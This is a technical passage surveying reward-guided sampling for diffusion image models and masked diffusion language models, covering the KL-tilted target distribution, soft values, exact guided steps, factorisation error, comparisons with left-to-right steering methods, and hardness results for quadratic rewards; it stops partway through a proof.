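# Steering diffusion image models and masked diffusion language models toward a reward at sampling time

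## The models, the reward and the target distribution

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates an image, a text or some other object by starting from pure noise and removing the noise over many small steps. Diffusion is the standard method for generating images, and since about 2024 diffusion language models have come close to ordinary left-to-right ones, at least at small scale. Both learn to imitate their training data, but a user often wants something narrower, such as pictures that people find attractive or a stretch of DNA that switches a gene on strongly. For many of these goals, someone has written or trained a reward function, r, that scores a finished output.

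Reward-guided sampling, often called inference-time alignment, raises the reward of a model's outputs by changing how they are drawn, without changing the network's weights. In the simplest version, best-of-N, a user draws N finished outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, warn that this can be very inefficient when the reward is hard to optimise. Most other methods intervene during generation, while the output is still partly noise. Comparing the methods requires defining the distribution that a perfect method would sample from, which depends on how the two kinds of model generate outputs.

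### Removing noise from an image

Training starts by spoiling clean images. Take an image $x_0$. (Many large systems work on a compressed code of the image instead of its pixels, which changes nothing below.) For $t = 1, \dots, T$, shrink the current image slightly and add a little Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\gamma_t}\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\gamma_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Each $\gamma_t$ is slightly below 1. (Most papers write $\alpha_t$, but this report uses α for something else.) The running product $\bar\gamma_t = \gamma_1\gamma_2\cdots\gamma_t$ measures how much of the original signal remains at time t. It falls from 1 for the clean image to about 0 at $t = T$, where only noise remains. The network receives $x_t$ and learns to output the one-step prediction $\hat x_0(x_t)$, which is the average of the clean images that could have produced $x_t$. When $x_t$ is very noisy, this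 prediction is blurry because it averages many different possible images.

Generation draws $x_T$ from pure noise and runs t down to 0. In the form that Uehara and colleagues give, one reverse step draws $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian:

$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal N\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\gamma_t}\,(1-\bar\gamma_{t-1})\,x_t + \sqrt{\bar\gamma_{t-1}}\,(1-\gamma_t)\,\hat x_0(x_t)}{1-\bar\gamma_t},\ \sigma_t^2 I\right), \qquad \sigma_t^2=\frac{(1-\gamma_t)(1-\bar\gamma_{t-1})}{1-\bar\gamma_t}$$

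The mean is a weighted mix of the current noisy image and the one-step prediction, and the variance $\sigma_t^2$ sets how much fresh noise the sampler adds. The prediction gets very little weight in the early steps. At the last step, $\bar\gamma_0 = 1$, so the sampler adds no noise and outputs the prediction. The network makes a new prediction at every step from a slightly cleaner image, so later predictions can differ from the blurry first one.

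### Revealing the tokens of a text

Adding a little Gaussian noise to a word has no clear meaning, so the forward process in a masked diffusion language model instead replaces tokens (words or pieces of words) at random with a mask symbol. A given token is still visible at time $t$ with probability $\bar\gamma_t$, and at $t = T$ every token is masked. For each masked position, the network learns to output a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the visible tokens. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the training of BERT, an older language model. The main difference is that the share of masked tokens varies at random in diffusion training.

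One reverse step treats each position $\ell$ separately. Kim (2026), in *VGAS*, writes it in this form:

$$p(x_{t-1}^{\ell}\mid x_t)=\begin{cases}\text{keep the token} & \text{if position } \ell \text{ is already visible}\\[2pt] (1-\rho_t)\,\delta_{\text{mask}}+\rho_t\,\hat p^{\,\ell}(\cdot\mid x_t) & \text{if it is masked}\end{cases}\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\bar\gamma_{t-1}-\bar\gamma_t}{1-\bar\gamma_t}$$

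A masked position stays masked with probability $1-\rho_t$ and otherwise receives a token drawn from the network's prediction $\hat p^{\,\ell}$. If the expected share of visible positions rises evenly over $T$ steps, then $\rho_t = 1/t$. With ten steps, each masked position is filled with probability 1/10 at the first step ($t = 10$) and with probability 1 at the last ($t = 1$), if it is still masked. In this plain version a visible token never changes again, although some newer samplers mask tokens a second time to correct them. The sampler draws the tokens that appear in the same step independently of one another.

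In practice, no large masked model fills positions in random order. *From Interface to Inference* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) describes sampling as two steps, choosing which masked positions to fill and then drawing a token for each. The sampler usually chooses the positions where the network is most confident, measured for instance by the probability of the top token or the gap between the probabilities of the top two.

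The masked models in use in late 2026 include the LLaDA family, the 7-billion-parameter Dream, and NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion models, which have 3 to 35 billion parameters. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) scaled LLaDA to 100 billion parameters in *LLaDA2.0*. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) presents Google's DiffusionGemma, a diffusion language model that uses random tokens as noise instead of masks.

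### The target distribution

Write p(x) for the probability that the base model produces the finished output x. (For a model that takes a prompt, p means the distribution given that prompt.) Maximising reward alone would throw away most of what the base model has learned. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example of a molecule generator: push hard enough for binding affinity and it yields molecules that look unnatural and that no chemist could make. The standard remedy puts a price on straying from p, and the usual measure of straying is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a candidate distribution q,

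$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. If q gives any probability to an output that p never produces, it is infinite. The objective is to choose q so as to maximise

$$J(q)=\mathbb E_{x\sim q}[r(x)]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

where the temperature α sets the price. To find the best q, rewrite the reward as $r(x)=\alpha\log\exp(r(x)/\alpha)$ and put both terms under one sum:

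$$J(q)=-\alpha\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)\exp(r(x)/\alpha)}$$

The expression in the denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Let $Z=\sum_x p(x)\exp(r(x)/\alpha)$ be its actual sum and define

$$p^\star(x)=\frac{p(x)\exp(r(x)/\alpha)}{Z}$$

Then $J(q)=\alpha\log Z-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^\star)$. The first term does not depend on $q$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only at $q=p^\star$, so $p^\star$ is the unique maximizer of $J$. It is the target distribution, which is the base model's distribution with each output's probability multiplied by its exponentiated reward.

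For example, suppose a text has two tokens, each either A or B. The base model assigns higher probability to texts whose tokens match, and the reward is highest for AB.

| Text | Base probability p | exp(r/α) | Product | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.222 |
| BB | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.222 |
| AB | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.500 |
| BA | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.056 |

The products sum to Z = 1.8, and dividing each by 1.8 gives the last column. AB rises from a tenth of the outputs to half. The other three fall but keep their proportions to one another, because they all have the same reward.

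With α = 1, the reward of AB is log 9, about 2.20. The base model scores 0.22 on the objective, since it produces AB a tenth of the time and its KL term is zero. Always producing AB gives a reward of 2.20 but a KL term of log 10, about 2.30, so the score is −0.11. The target distribution has an expected reward of 1.10 and a KL term of 0.51, so it scores 0.59, which matches the derived value of log 1.8.

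With the reward fixed, halving α squares the factor from 9 to 81 and raises AB's share of the target to 90 percent. Doubling α reduces the factor to 3 and AB's share to 25 percent. If p gives a text probability zero, so does the target, whatever the value of α, so steering toward this target can only produce outputs the base model could already have produced.

Ordinary conditioning is a special case. If α = 1 and the reward is a classifier's log-probability for a label y given x, the target is proportional to $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$. By Bayes' rule, this is the base model's distribution over outputs with label y.

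### The sampler is part of the target

Here p is the distribution of what the sampler in use actually produces. Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026) define it this way in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, as do Uehara and colleagues. Changing the sampler therefore changes the target distribution, even if the weights, the reward and α stay the same.

The target distribution depends on the number of sampling steps. The base probabilities in the table are for a sampler that reveals one token at a time. If the sampler instead reveals both tokens at once, it draws each one independently, with A and B equally likely. All four texts then have probability 0.25, and the base model's preference for matching tokens is lost. Under the same reward, Z becomes 3 and the target probability of AB rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

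Real models lose correlations in the same way. Kuleshov and colleagues mention outputs such as "she sell", where each word fits the context but the two don't fit together. *Error Bounds and Optimal Schedules for Masked Diffusions with Factorized Approximations* (Lavenant and Zanella, 2025) splits the gap between a masked sampler's distribution and the data distribution into a learning error, from imperfect predictions, and a factorisation error, from drawing several tokens as if they were independent. The factorisation error is zero at one token per step and generally grows as the number of steps falls. For N tokens drawn in K steps from a vocabulary of size V, it can be as large as $(N-K)\log V$. In the two-token example, this bound is log 2, or 0.69, and the actual error is 0.19. *Masked diffusion as random sequential adsorption* (2026) analyses an exactly solvable model in which the exact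 sampler follows the data distribution at every step, while the parallel sampler drifts away from it.

Step count also affects image samplers, though less visibly. The Gaussian in the reverse step is a good approximation only when the step is small, so twenty and two hundred steps give slightly different distributions.

The rule for choosing which positions to unmask also affects p. Lavenant and Zanella prove that if a network gave the exact joint distribution of any group of tokens given any others, every unmasking order would produce the same texts with the same probabilities. Trained networks fall short of that, and as Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026) explain in *DUEL*, one masked model defines a whole family of distributions, one for each unmasking rule. Kim and colleagues had several 7-billion-parameter models write 256-token Python programs, one token per step, changing only the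 rule. Filling the blank where the model was most confident first produced programs with much the same structure as writing strictly left to right, while random order produced more varied ones. They also note that confidence-based rules often give less diverse text than left-to-right sampling. This matters for steering because a reward can only reweight the range of texts that p supplies. Their runs used a token temperature of 0.2, which sharpened each prediction toward its likeliest tokens. This also changes p, and at that temperature even a perfect network would not in general give the same distribution in every order.

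A fixed unmasking rule makes it practical to compute the exact probability of a text. Under random unmasking, that probability is a sum over all the orders in which the tokens could have appeared, and there are too many to add up. A deterministic rule leaves only one order, so Turok and colleagues compute the exact probability by replaying generation with the true tokens and adding up their log-probabilities. The figure usually quoted for masked models is a bound that assumes random unmasking, so it describes a p that hardly anyone samples from. For the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA on Wikipedia text, the upper bound on perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts, where lower is better) is 15.29, while the exact value under a confidence rule is 14.50.

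Classifier-free guidance, the common way of making an image follow its prompt, moves p in a less obvious manner. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt y and one without, and the sampler uses the mix

$$(1-w)\,\hat x_0(x_t)+w\,\hat x_0(x_t,y)$$

At w = 1 this is the ordinary prompted model, and users raise w so that the image matches the prompt more closely. The outputs do not follow the distribution proportional to $p_0(x)\,p(y\mid x)^w$, where $p_0$ is the unprompted distribution, even though the formula at a single noise level suggests they would. Chen, Xu and Bu (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization*, show the mismatch on a mixture of two Gaussian clouds in the plane, where the ingredients of each guided step have exact formulas. As w rises, the clouds of guided samples tighten and move apart more sharply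 than they would under that distribution. At w = 5 the clouds are too narrow, and some points land where the original data are rare. The mismatch arises because the sampler applies the mix at every noise level and the effects accumulate. The resulting distribution has no explicit formula but is still well defined, and steering a guided image model toward a reward means targeting this distribution times exp(r/α).

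Two experiments that steer the same network with the same reward and the same α may still have different target distributions if they differ in step count, unmasking rule or guidance scale. Comparing their results is of little use unless these settings match.

### Changing the weights instead

Fine-tuning pursues the same objective by adjusting the weights, typically through reinforcement learning, until the network's ordinary samples score well. Uehara and colleagues point out that the tilted distribution is implicitly the goal there too, although errors in optimisation and function fitting keep the trained model from matching it exactly. Training takes a lot of compute, requires access to the weights, and must be repeated for each new reward. Steering only requires sampling the base model's reverse steps, but it adds computation to every output. A user can also combine the two, with the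 fine-tuned model serving as p.

### The soft value and the exact guided step

The reward scores finished outputs, so a sampler at time t cannot apply it to $x_t$ directly. It needs a number for how promising $x_t$ is. The right number is the soft value,

$$v_t(x_t)=\alpha\log\,\mathbb E\big[\exp(r(x_0)/\alpha)\,\big|\,x_t\big]$$

where the average runs over all the ways the base model could finish from $x_t$. For a finished output, $v_0=r$. (Notation varies: Kim writes β for α, and Madhow and colleagues leave out the leading α.) Because of the exponential, good continuations count for more than bad ones. The soft value is never lower than the plain average reward of the continuations, and as α shrinks it approaches the best reward still within reach.

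Finishing from $x_t$ means taking one step to some $x_{t-1}$ and finishing from there, so the averages nest:

$$\exp\!\big(v_t(x_t)/\alpha\big)=\sum_{x_{t-1}}p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\,\exp\!\big(v_{t-1}(x_{t-1})/\alpha\big)$$

For images, the sum is an integral. In reinforcement learning, this recursion is called a soft Bellman equation. It starts from the reward at time 0 and moves toward noisier states, opposite to the direction of generation.

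The exact guided step takes the base model's reverse step and reweights each possible next state by its exponentiated soft value:

$$p^\star(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)=p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\,\frac{\exp(v_{t-1}(x_{t-1})/\alpha)}{\exp(v_t(x_t)/\alpha)}$$

By the recursion, the denominator is just what makes these probabilities sum to one. The starting noise gets the same treatment, $p^\star(x_T)=p(x_T)\exp(v_T(x_T)/\alpha)/Z$. Now multiply the start and all the steps along one path from noise to a finished output. Each intermediate soft value appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, and cancels. Only the reward at the end and the constant Z remain:

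$$p^\star(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p^\star(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)=\Big[p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\Big]\frac{\exp(r(x_0)/\alpha)}{Z}$$

The term in brackets is the base model's probability of that path. Summing this probability over all paths that end in the same $x_0$ gives $p(x_0)$, and the right-hand side becomes the target distribution. Uehara and colleagues state this as a theorem, and it holds for both images and masked text.

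An image model starts from random noise $x_T$, which may also need reweighting, and Madhow and colleagues include this step explicitly. A masked model always starts from the same fully masked text, so there is nothing to reweight. When an image sampler adds plenty of fresh noise at later steps, $x_T$ carries little information about the final image, so $v_T$ is nearly constant and the correction hardly matters. But some popular image samplers, including the one that Chen and colleagues analyse, add no noise after the start. Each later step then has only one possible outcome, so reweighting it does nothing and the entire tilt has to come from the choice of $x_T$.

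The two-token example illustrates the guided step. The sampler reveals the first token and then the second. In the table, the base model picks A or B as the first token with probability 0.5 each, and the second token matches the first with probability 0.8.

The recursion starts from the finished texts. From the state "A, mask", the base model finishes as AA with probability 0.8 and as AB with probability 0.2, so the state's exponentiated value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6. From "B, mask", both endings have weight 1, so the exponentiated value is 1. One step back, the fully masked text has the value 0.5 × 2.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.8, which is Z again.

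Guided sampling then starts with the first token, which should be A with probability 0.5 × 2.6 / 1.8 = 0.722. After an A, the second token should be B with probability 0.2 × 9 / 2.6 = 0.692, compared with 0.2 under the base model. After a B, the reward makes no difference, so the second token keeps its base probabilities of 0.8 for B and 0.2 for A. Multiplying the probabilities of the two tokens gives 0.722 × 0.692 = 0.5 for AB, 0.722 × 0.308 = 0.222 for AA, 0.278 × 0.8 = 0.222 for BB and 0.278 × 0.2 = 0.056 for BA, which are the values in the last column of the table. Revealing the second token first gives the same four values, and in that case the second token should be B with probability 0.722.

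Most of the difficulty is in drawing the first token correctly. A sampler with no look-ahead would choose the first token 50–50 and apply the reward only when choosing the second. It would produce AB 35 percent of the time instead of 50, because half its texts would begin with B. The average reward also can't replace the soft value. With α = 1, the state "A, mask" has an average reward of 0.44 but a soft value of 0.96, and a first step that used the average would choose A with probability 0.61, which is too low.

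Looking ahead took almost no computation here because only four texts are possible. With 32 blanks left and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the average in the soft value covers roughly $10^{150}$ completions, so every working sampler estimates it instead.

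## Why diffusion is harder to steer than left-to-right generation

Ordinary language models, called autoregressive, write from left to right, one token at a time. Steering one of them toward a reward has the same target distribution and involves the same enormous average over possible endings. It is still easier in several respects. An unfinished text is a prefix, which a reward model can read as normal writing. The next step is a choice among the tokens of one vocabulary. And the probability of a finished text y with n tokens is an exact product,

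$$p(y)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

which takes a single network pass to compute.

### Two ways to steer a left-to-right model

At each position, *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) takes the language model's k most probable next tokens. A small reward model scores the text so far with each candidate appended, and the sampler multiplies that candidate's probability by exp(score/α) before drawing the next token.

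The reward model must therefore score prefixes, so Deng and Raffel train it to do this. Each training text has a label for, say, toxicity, and the model learns to predict that label after every token. Because the training penalises squared error, the prediction tends toward the average label of the texts that share a beginning. The method only approximates the target distribution, because it uses an average reward instead of a soft value and takes that average over the training texts instead of the base model's continuations. In tests on GPT-2 Large, it still gave the lowest average maximum toxicity of all the methods compared, including several that retrain the model.

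The method can also add little computation. The reward model processes text left to right too, so its internal results for earlier tokens stay the same when a new token is added and can be stored for reuse. With the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, the method added about 3 percent to the computation. With GPT-2 Large, which is much closer in size to the reward model, generation took 3.4 times as much computation.

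A quite different method, QAlign, revises whole texts. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, start from a text y that the model has written, pick a position at random, keep everything before it and let the model write a new ending. They accept the new text y′ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y')-r(y)}{\alpha}\right)\frac{|y|}{|y'|}\right\}$$

and otherwise keep y. After enough rounds, the texts that this chain visits follow the target distribution. The length ratio is there because a longer text has more positions to pick from.

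The base model's probabilities cancel out of the formula. The general rule for such chains (Metropolis–Hastings) requires the ratio p(y′)/p(y). By the product formula, the shared beginning cancels, which leaves the ratio of the two endings' probabilities. The rule also divides by the ratio of the proposal probabilities, which is identical because the model generates the endings. QAlign therefore relies on the exact product without computing it, so it works on a closed model that returns only text.

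In the two-token example, redrawing the second token of AA gives B with probability 0.2, and the chain always accepts this change because AB has the higher reward. Redrawing the second token of AB gives A with probability 0.8, and the chain accepts this change one time in nine. Under the target distribution, the flow from AA to AB is 0.222 × 0.2 = 0.044, which equals the flow back, 0.5 × 0.8 / 9 = 0.044.

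QAlign, using a reward model trained for the task, raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 35 percent relative to a single answer. Its accuracy did not fall as the computation per question grew, but best-of-N's did.

### Scoring an unfinished output

Scoring unfinished samples is difficult for both images and text. Image reward models are trained on clean images, so their scores for very noisy ones mean little. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) describes the usual workarounds as a choice between a biased estimate and one that has high variance and takes a lot of compute.

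Some partial states are hard to judge even with a perfect reward. In *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model*, Jeon, Vuong and Tao (2026) use Sudoku as one of their tests, where checking a full grid is trivial. They judge a partly filled grid by whether it breaks a rule. This check is quick but can be badly wrong, because a grid may break no rule and still have no solution.

Prefixes have this problem too, as the special training in reward-augmented decoding shows, but there are far fewer of them. A 20-token text has 21 prefixes, counting the empty one and the whole text, but about a million partly masked versions, since any subset of its positions may be hidden. A value model for masked text must give sensible estimates for every version the sampler may reach. It also loses most of the savings from reusing stored results, because even a left-to-right reward model must reprocess everything after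 a token that is filled in mid-text.

### Too many next states to list

With a left-to-right model, a sampler can weigh every option for the next token. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) learns a twisting function, a positive function of the prefix that is large when good endings are likely. The best proposal for the next token then multiplies each token's base probability by the function's value for the prefix extended with that token, and divides by the sum of these products over the vocabulary. The sum has perhaps 50,000 terms, but the network can be designed to produce them all at once.

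For a masked model that may fill any of its blanks in one step, the sum is much longer. *Unlocking Guidance for Discrete State-Space Diffusion and Flow Models* (Nisonoff, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) counts $S^D$ terms for D positions with S possible values each, which is again about $10^{150}$ for 32 blanks and 50,000 tokens. The paper shortens the sum by treating time as continuous. Positions that change independently never change at exactly the same instant, so only $D(S-1)+1$ next states remain, about 1.6 million here. This is exact only in the limit of very short steps, and each term still requires one evaluation of the model that predicts the reward.

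If a rule first picks which blank to fill, the list shrinks further, to one option per vocabulary token, as in left-to-right generation. The long list therefore comes from filling several blanks at once, which a masked model doesn't have to do.

The number of possible next states matters less for images than for text, even though an image has infinitely many, because the soft value is close to a linear function of the image over a small enough step. Multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function only moves its mean, from μ to μ + σ²g/α, where σ² is the step's variance and g is the gradient of the soft value. The sampler therefore needs a good estimate of g, but it doesn't have to sum over next states.

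### Tokens drawn separately

In one pass, a masked model outputs a marginal distribution for each blank, which gives the probability of each token at that position alone, but not the joint distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of tokens. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) illustrates the difference with a prompt whose answer is either "Harry Potter" or "Star Wars", with two blanks. If the titles are equally likely, the correct marginals are half "Harry" and half "Star" for the first blank, and half "Potter" and half "Wars" for the second. Sampling each blank independently produces "Harry Wars" or "Star Potter" half the time, even though both marginals are correct.

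This is the source of the factorisation error. For a set S of positions filled together, *Attention-Discounted Adaptive Sampler for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the error of a single step as

$$\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(x^{S})\ \Big\|\ \prod_{i\in S}q(x^{i})\Big)$$

where q is the true distribution given the visible text. For the two titles it is log 2, or 0.69. The quantity contains nothing about the model, so better training cannot reduce it, and *ParallelBench* (2025) likewise concludes that token dependencies limit even an optimal model. By the chain rule, as *Walk fast but be careful* (2026) points out, filling one blank at a time avoids it.

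This defect comes from the base model, since "Harry Wars" is already in p before any steering begins. But steering adds another mismatch, even where the base model has none. Suppose a step fills two independent blanks, each with A or B at equal odds. Let exp(r/α) be 9 for a matching pair and 1 for the others. The target then gives AA and BB 45 percent each, and AB and BA 5 percent each. Each token on its own is still A half the time, so a method that adjusts each position separately and gets every marginal right changes nothing. Half of its pairs still fail to match, compared with a tenth in the target. The method could collect more reward by favouring A in both positions, but then it would lose most of the BB outputs.

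Image samplers also draw the noise for each pixel independently. Correlations between pixels build up over many steps, and smaller steps reduce the error, much as revealing fewer tokens at a time does for text.

### The probability of an output and of a path

*Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (Raajesh, Shah and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the product of token probabilities used in left-to-right generation with the sum over unmasking orders that random unmasking requires. In the two-token example, AB can appear first token first, with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05 (the first factor is the choice of position), or second token first, with the same probability. These add up to 0.1, the correct probability of AB. A text of 20 tokens has $2.4\times10^{18}$ orders, so a bound on the probability is usually computed instead of the full sum. The probability of an image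 involves an integral over all the noisy images that could have come before it, and it is also usually replaced by a bound.

The probability of a single path, by contrast, is just the product of the probabilities of its steps. Raajesh and colleagues stress that each step of a masked model involves two decisions, which tokens to draw and which positions to keep, and that earlier work on fine-tuning had counted only the tokens. They chose positions at random, favouring those where the model was more confident, and included the probability of that choice in the product. On GSM8K, their fine-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA reached 87.1 percent, compared with 84.8 percent for a method that counted only tokens. Part of that gain may come from the new way of choosing positions rather than from including its probability.

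Researchers who trained the model's weights had to merge steps to save computation, because the probabilities along a path must be recomputed after every weight update. Steering doesn't change the weights, so a sampler can record each step's probability as it generates.

For steering, path probabilities are usually enough. The exact guided steps were derived by tilting whole paths by exp(r/α), and the finished outputs of the tilted paths follow the target distribution. QAlign's cancellation carries over for the same reason. Store the path that produced an output, pick a random time t, keep the path down to $x_t$ and let the base model finish again from there. The kept steps cancel and the redrawn ones cancel against the proposal, so the chain should accept the new output x′ in place of x with probability

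$$\min\{1,\ \exp((r(x')-r(x))/\alpha)\}$$

The length ratio drops out because every path has T steps. The chain never requires computing p(x). The sampler must have some randomness after the start, since otherwise every rerun from $x_t$ ends in the same output.

An output's own probability is still useful for other purposes, such as reporting how typical a steered text is of the base model. Turok and colleagues showed that a deterministic unmasking rule makes this probability computable.

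### Gradients that stop at the tokens

Many reward models are neural networks, so a program can compute which small change to their input would raise the score fastest. The sampler can make that change to an image, for example by making a pixel slightly brighter, but not to text, because a token can't change by a small amount.

*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout et al., 2026) describes two workarounds and the problem with each. A language model turns every token into an embedding, a list of numbers, before processing it. One workaround gives the reward model a weighted average of the embeddings of all candidate tokens, which varies smoothly. But the average of the embeddings for "Harry" and "Star" is not the embedding of any word, and the reward model has only processed embeddings of real words. The other workaround, the straight-through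 estimator, scores a sampled real token and then applies the resulting gradient as if it belonged to the average. The score is reliable, but the gradient was computed at the token instead of the average, and the error grows with the distance between them. Both problems are worst in the early steps, when the network's predictions are most spread out.

Left-to-right models also generate discrete tokens, but steering them depends less on gradients because a sampler can score each of the k most probable next tokens. When a masked model fills many blanks per step, there are too many combinations to list, and because the tokens are discrete, there is no exact gradient through them either.

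### Where left-to-right models have no advantage

The largest difficulty, estimating the soft value, is common to diffusion and left-to-right generation. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that the exponentiated soft value of a prefix is typically intractable to compute and that small errors in it can accumulate.

The paper's simplest example has three tokens, a, b and c. The base model picks each with equal probability, and the reward rules out any text that contains a c. The correct sampler therefore picks a or b with equal probability at every position. If the estimated value is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest token is an a, then with ε = 0.1 the sampler picks a with probability 0.524 instead of 0.5. This small bias becomes easy to detect in a long text. The total variation distance from the target, which is the largest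 difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event, is about 0.19 for 100 tokens and 0.55 for 1,000.

In another of their examples, the value estimate is correct but arrives one token late. It contains no information about the token being chosen, so despite the steering, the sampler produces the base model's distribution.

Recent work on left-to-right steering still focuses largely on this problem. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) trains a value model for individual tokens and intervenes only at the positions where the choice of token matters most.

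Diffusion and left-to-right generation also share mathematics. Madhow and colleagues' equations for soft values and guided steps cover both diffusion and autoregressive models of bounded length, treating a prefix as an intermediate state. Jeon and colleagues take a sampler that Rohatgi and colleagues designed for prefixes and extend it to masked text, using the same definition of value.

Diffusion even has an advantage in estimating that value. From any intermediate state, one network pass predicts the entire finished output, which an ordinary reward model can score. *Ψ-Sampler* (Yoon, Min and colleagues, 2025) calls this a key distinction from language models. A left-to-right model has to generate the rest of the text, one pass per token, to show how a prefix might end, so, as Uehara and colleagues note, left-to-right methods typically train a value model instead.

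A preview of the finished sample is least reliable in the early steps, when it would be most useful. An image predicted in one step is still blurry at that stage. In masked text, a preview that fills all the blanks at once samples each token independently from its own marginal distribution, so the reward model may score an incoherent phrase such as "Harry Wars", a mix of "Harry Potter" and "Star Wars".

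Masked models can also undo a choice with less rework. If the third word is wrong, a left-to-right sampler must delete everything after it to change it, while a masked sampler can mask that word alone and fill it in again. When Jeon and colleagues repaired strings of mismatched brackets, their sampler reached near-perfect accuracy in far fewer moves than samplers that could only delete from the end.

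Much of the extra difficulty for text comes from generating in parallel. If a masked sampler fills one blank per step, chosen by a fixed rule, its options at each step are just the tokens in the vocabulary, there is no mismatch between marginals and joint distribution, and its output probabilities are exact. But it gives up the speed that makes masked models attractive, because a 256-token text then takes 256 passes, and Kuleshov and colleagues point out that standard masked models must run the full network on every pass. Even then, the reward model must judge text that still has blanks in it. Image samplers have a similar problem, since smaller steps can reduce their errors but do not reveal the value of a noisy image.

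## When the target distribution can be sampled efficiently

The soft value is an average over too many completions to list, but for some rewards it can be computed without listing them. Most theorems about when this is possible assume that the base model's one-step prediction is exactly right at every noise level, so that any remaining difficulty comes from the steering. A sampler is called efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in d, the number of pixels or tokens. For images, the theorems usually measure accuracy by Wasserstein distance, which is small if moving the outputs of one distribution slightly turns it into the other.

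### Linear rewards

The simplest reward is a weighted sum of pixel values, $r(x)=b\cdot x$, such as the average brightness of an image. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, prove that the target distribution for any such reward is efficient to sample. Given a noisy image $x_t$, the base model's probability of a clean image $x_0$ is proportional to

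$$p(x_0)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_t-\sqrt{\bar\gamma_t}\,x_0\|^2}{2(1-\bar\gamma_t)}\right)$$

Multiplying out the square leaves only one term that contains both images, and it is linear in $x_0$. The reward adds another linear term, $b\cdot x_0/\alpha$, which has the same effect as moving $x_t$. The one-step prediction of the steered model is therefore the base model's prediction at a shifted input:

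$$\hat x_0^\star(x_t)=\hat x_0\!\left(x_t+\frac{1-\bar\gamma_t}{\sqrt{\bar\gamma_t}}\cdot\frac{b}{\alpha}\right)$$

Running the ordinary sampler with this prediction produces the target distribution, and each step still takes one network pass.

### Positive quadratic rewards

A quadratic reward, $r(x)=x^\top A x$, depends on products of pixel values. The rank of $A$ is the number of independent directions that affect the reward. If $A$ is positive, the reward grows as the image moves away from zero along those directions, which makes it useful for finding rare or novel outputs.

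Moitra and colleagues reduce this case to linear rewards with an identity from physics, the Hubbard–Stratonovich transform. Suppose there is one direction ℓ, and $r(x)/\alpha=\tfrac12 s^2$ with $s=\ell\cdot x$. Then

$$e^{s^2/2}=\int \frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\;e^{zs}\,dz$$

For each fixed z, the factor $e^{zs}$ is the exponential of a linear reward, so the target is a mixture of linearly steered distributions, one for each z. The sampler draws z from a fine grid with the correct weights and then runs the linear method with that z.

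The weight of each z includes the average of $e^{zs}$ over the base model's outputs. Estimating this average directly can take exponentially many samples, because a few rare outputs dominate it. The algorithm instead raises z in small steps and estimates the ratio between neighbouring averages, using samples already steered to the previous step. With k directions, z has k coordinates and the grid grows exponentially in k, so the method is efficient only for a small, fixed number of directions. For positive rewards with many directions, Moitra and colleagues prove that no efficient sampler exists under a standard conjecture.

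### One negative direction is enough to make sampling hard

A negative quadratic reward favours images whose measurements are close to given values. Such rewards are used to fill in a missing part of a photograph or sharpen a blurred one. The transform does not apply to them, because it would have to express $e^{-s^2/2}$ as a mixture of exponentials $e^{zs}$ with positive weights. The logarithm of any such mixture is convex in $s$, but $-\tfrac12 s^2$ is concave.

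Moitra and colleagues show that no other method works in general either, even with a single direction. Their proof uses PARTITION, the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers $w_1,\dots,w_d$ splits into two groups with equal sums. Equivalently, is there a choice of signs $x_i=\pm1$ for which $w\cdot x=0$? Take a base model that picks every sign at random, and the reward (with α = 1)

$$r(x)=-(d+5)\,(w\cdot x)^2$$

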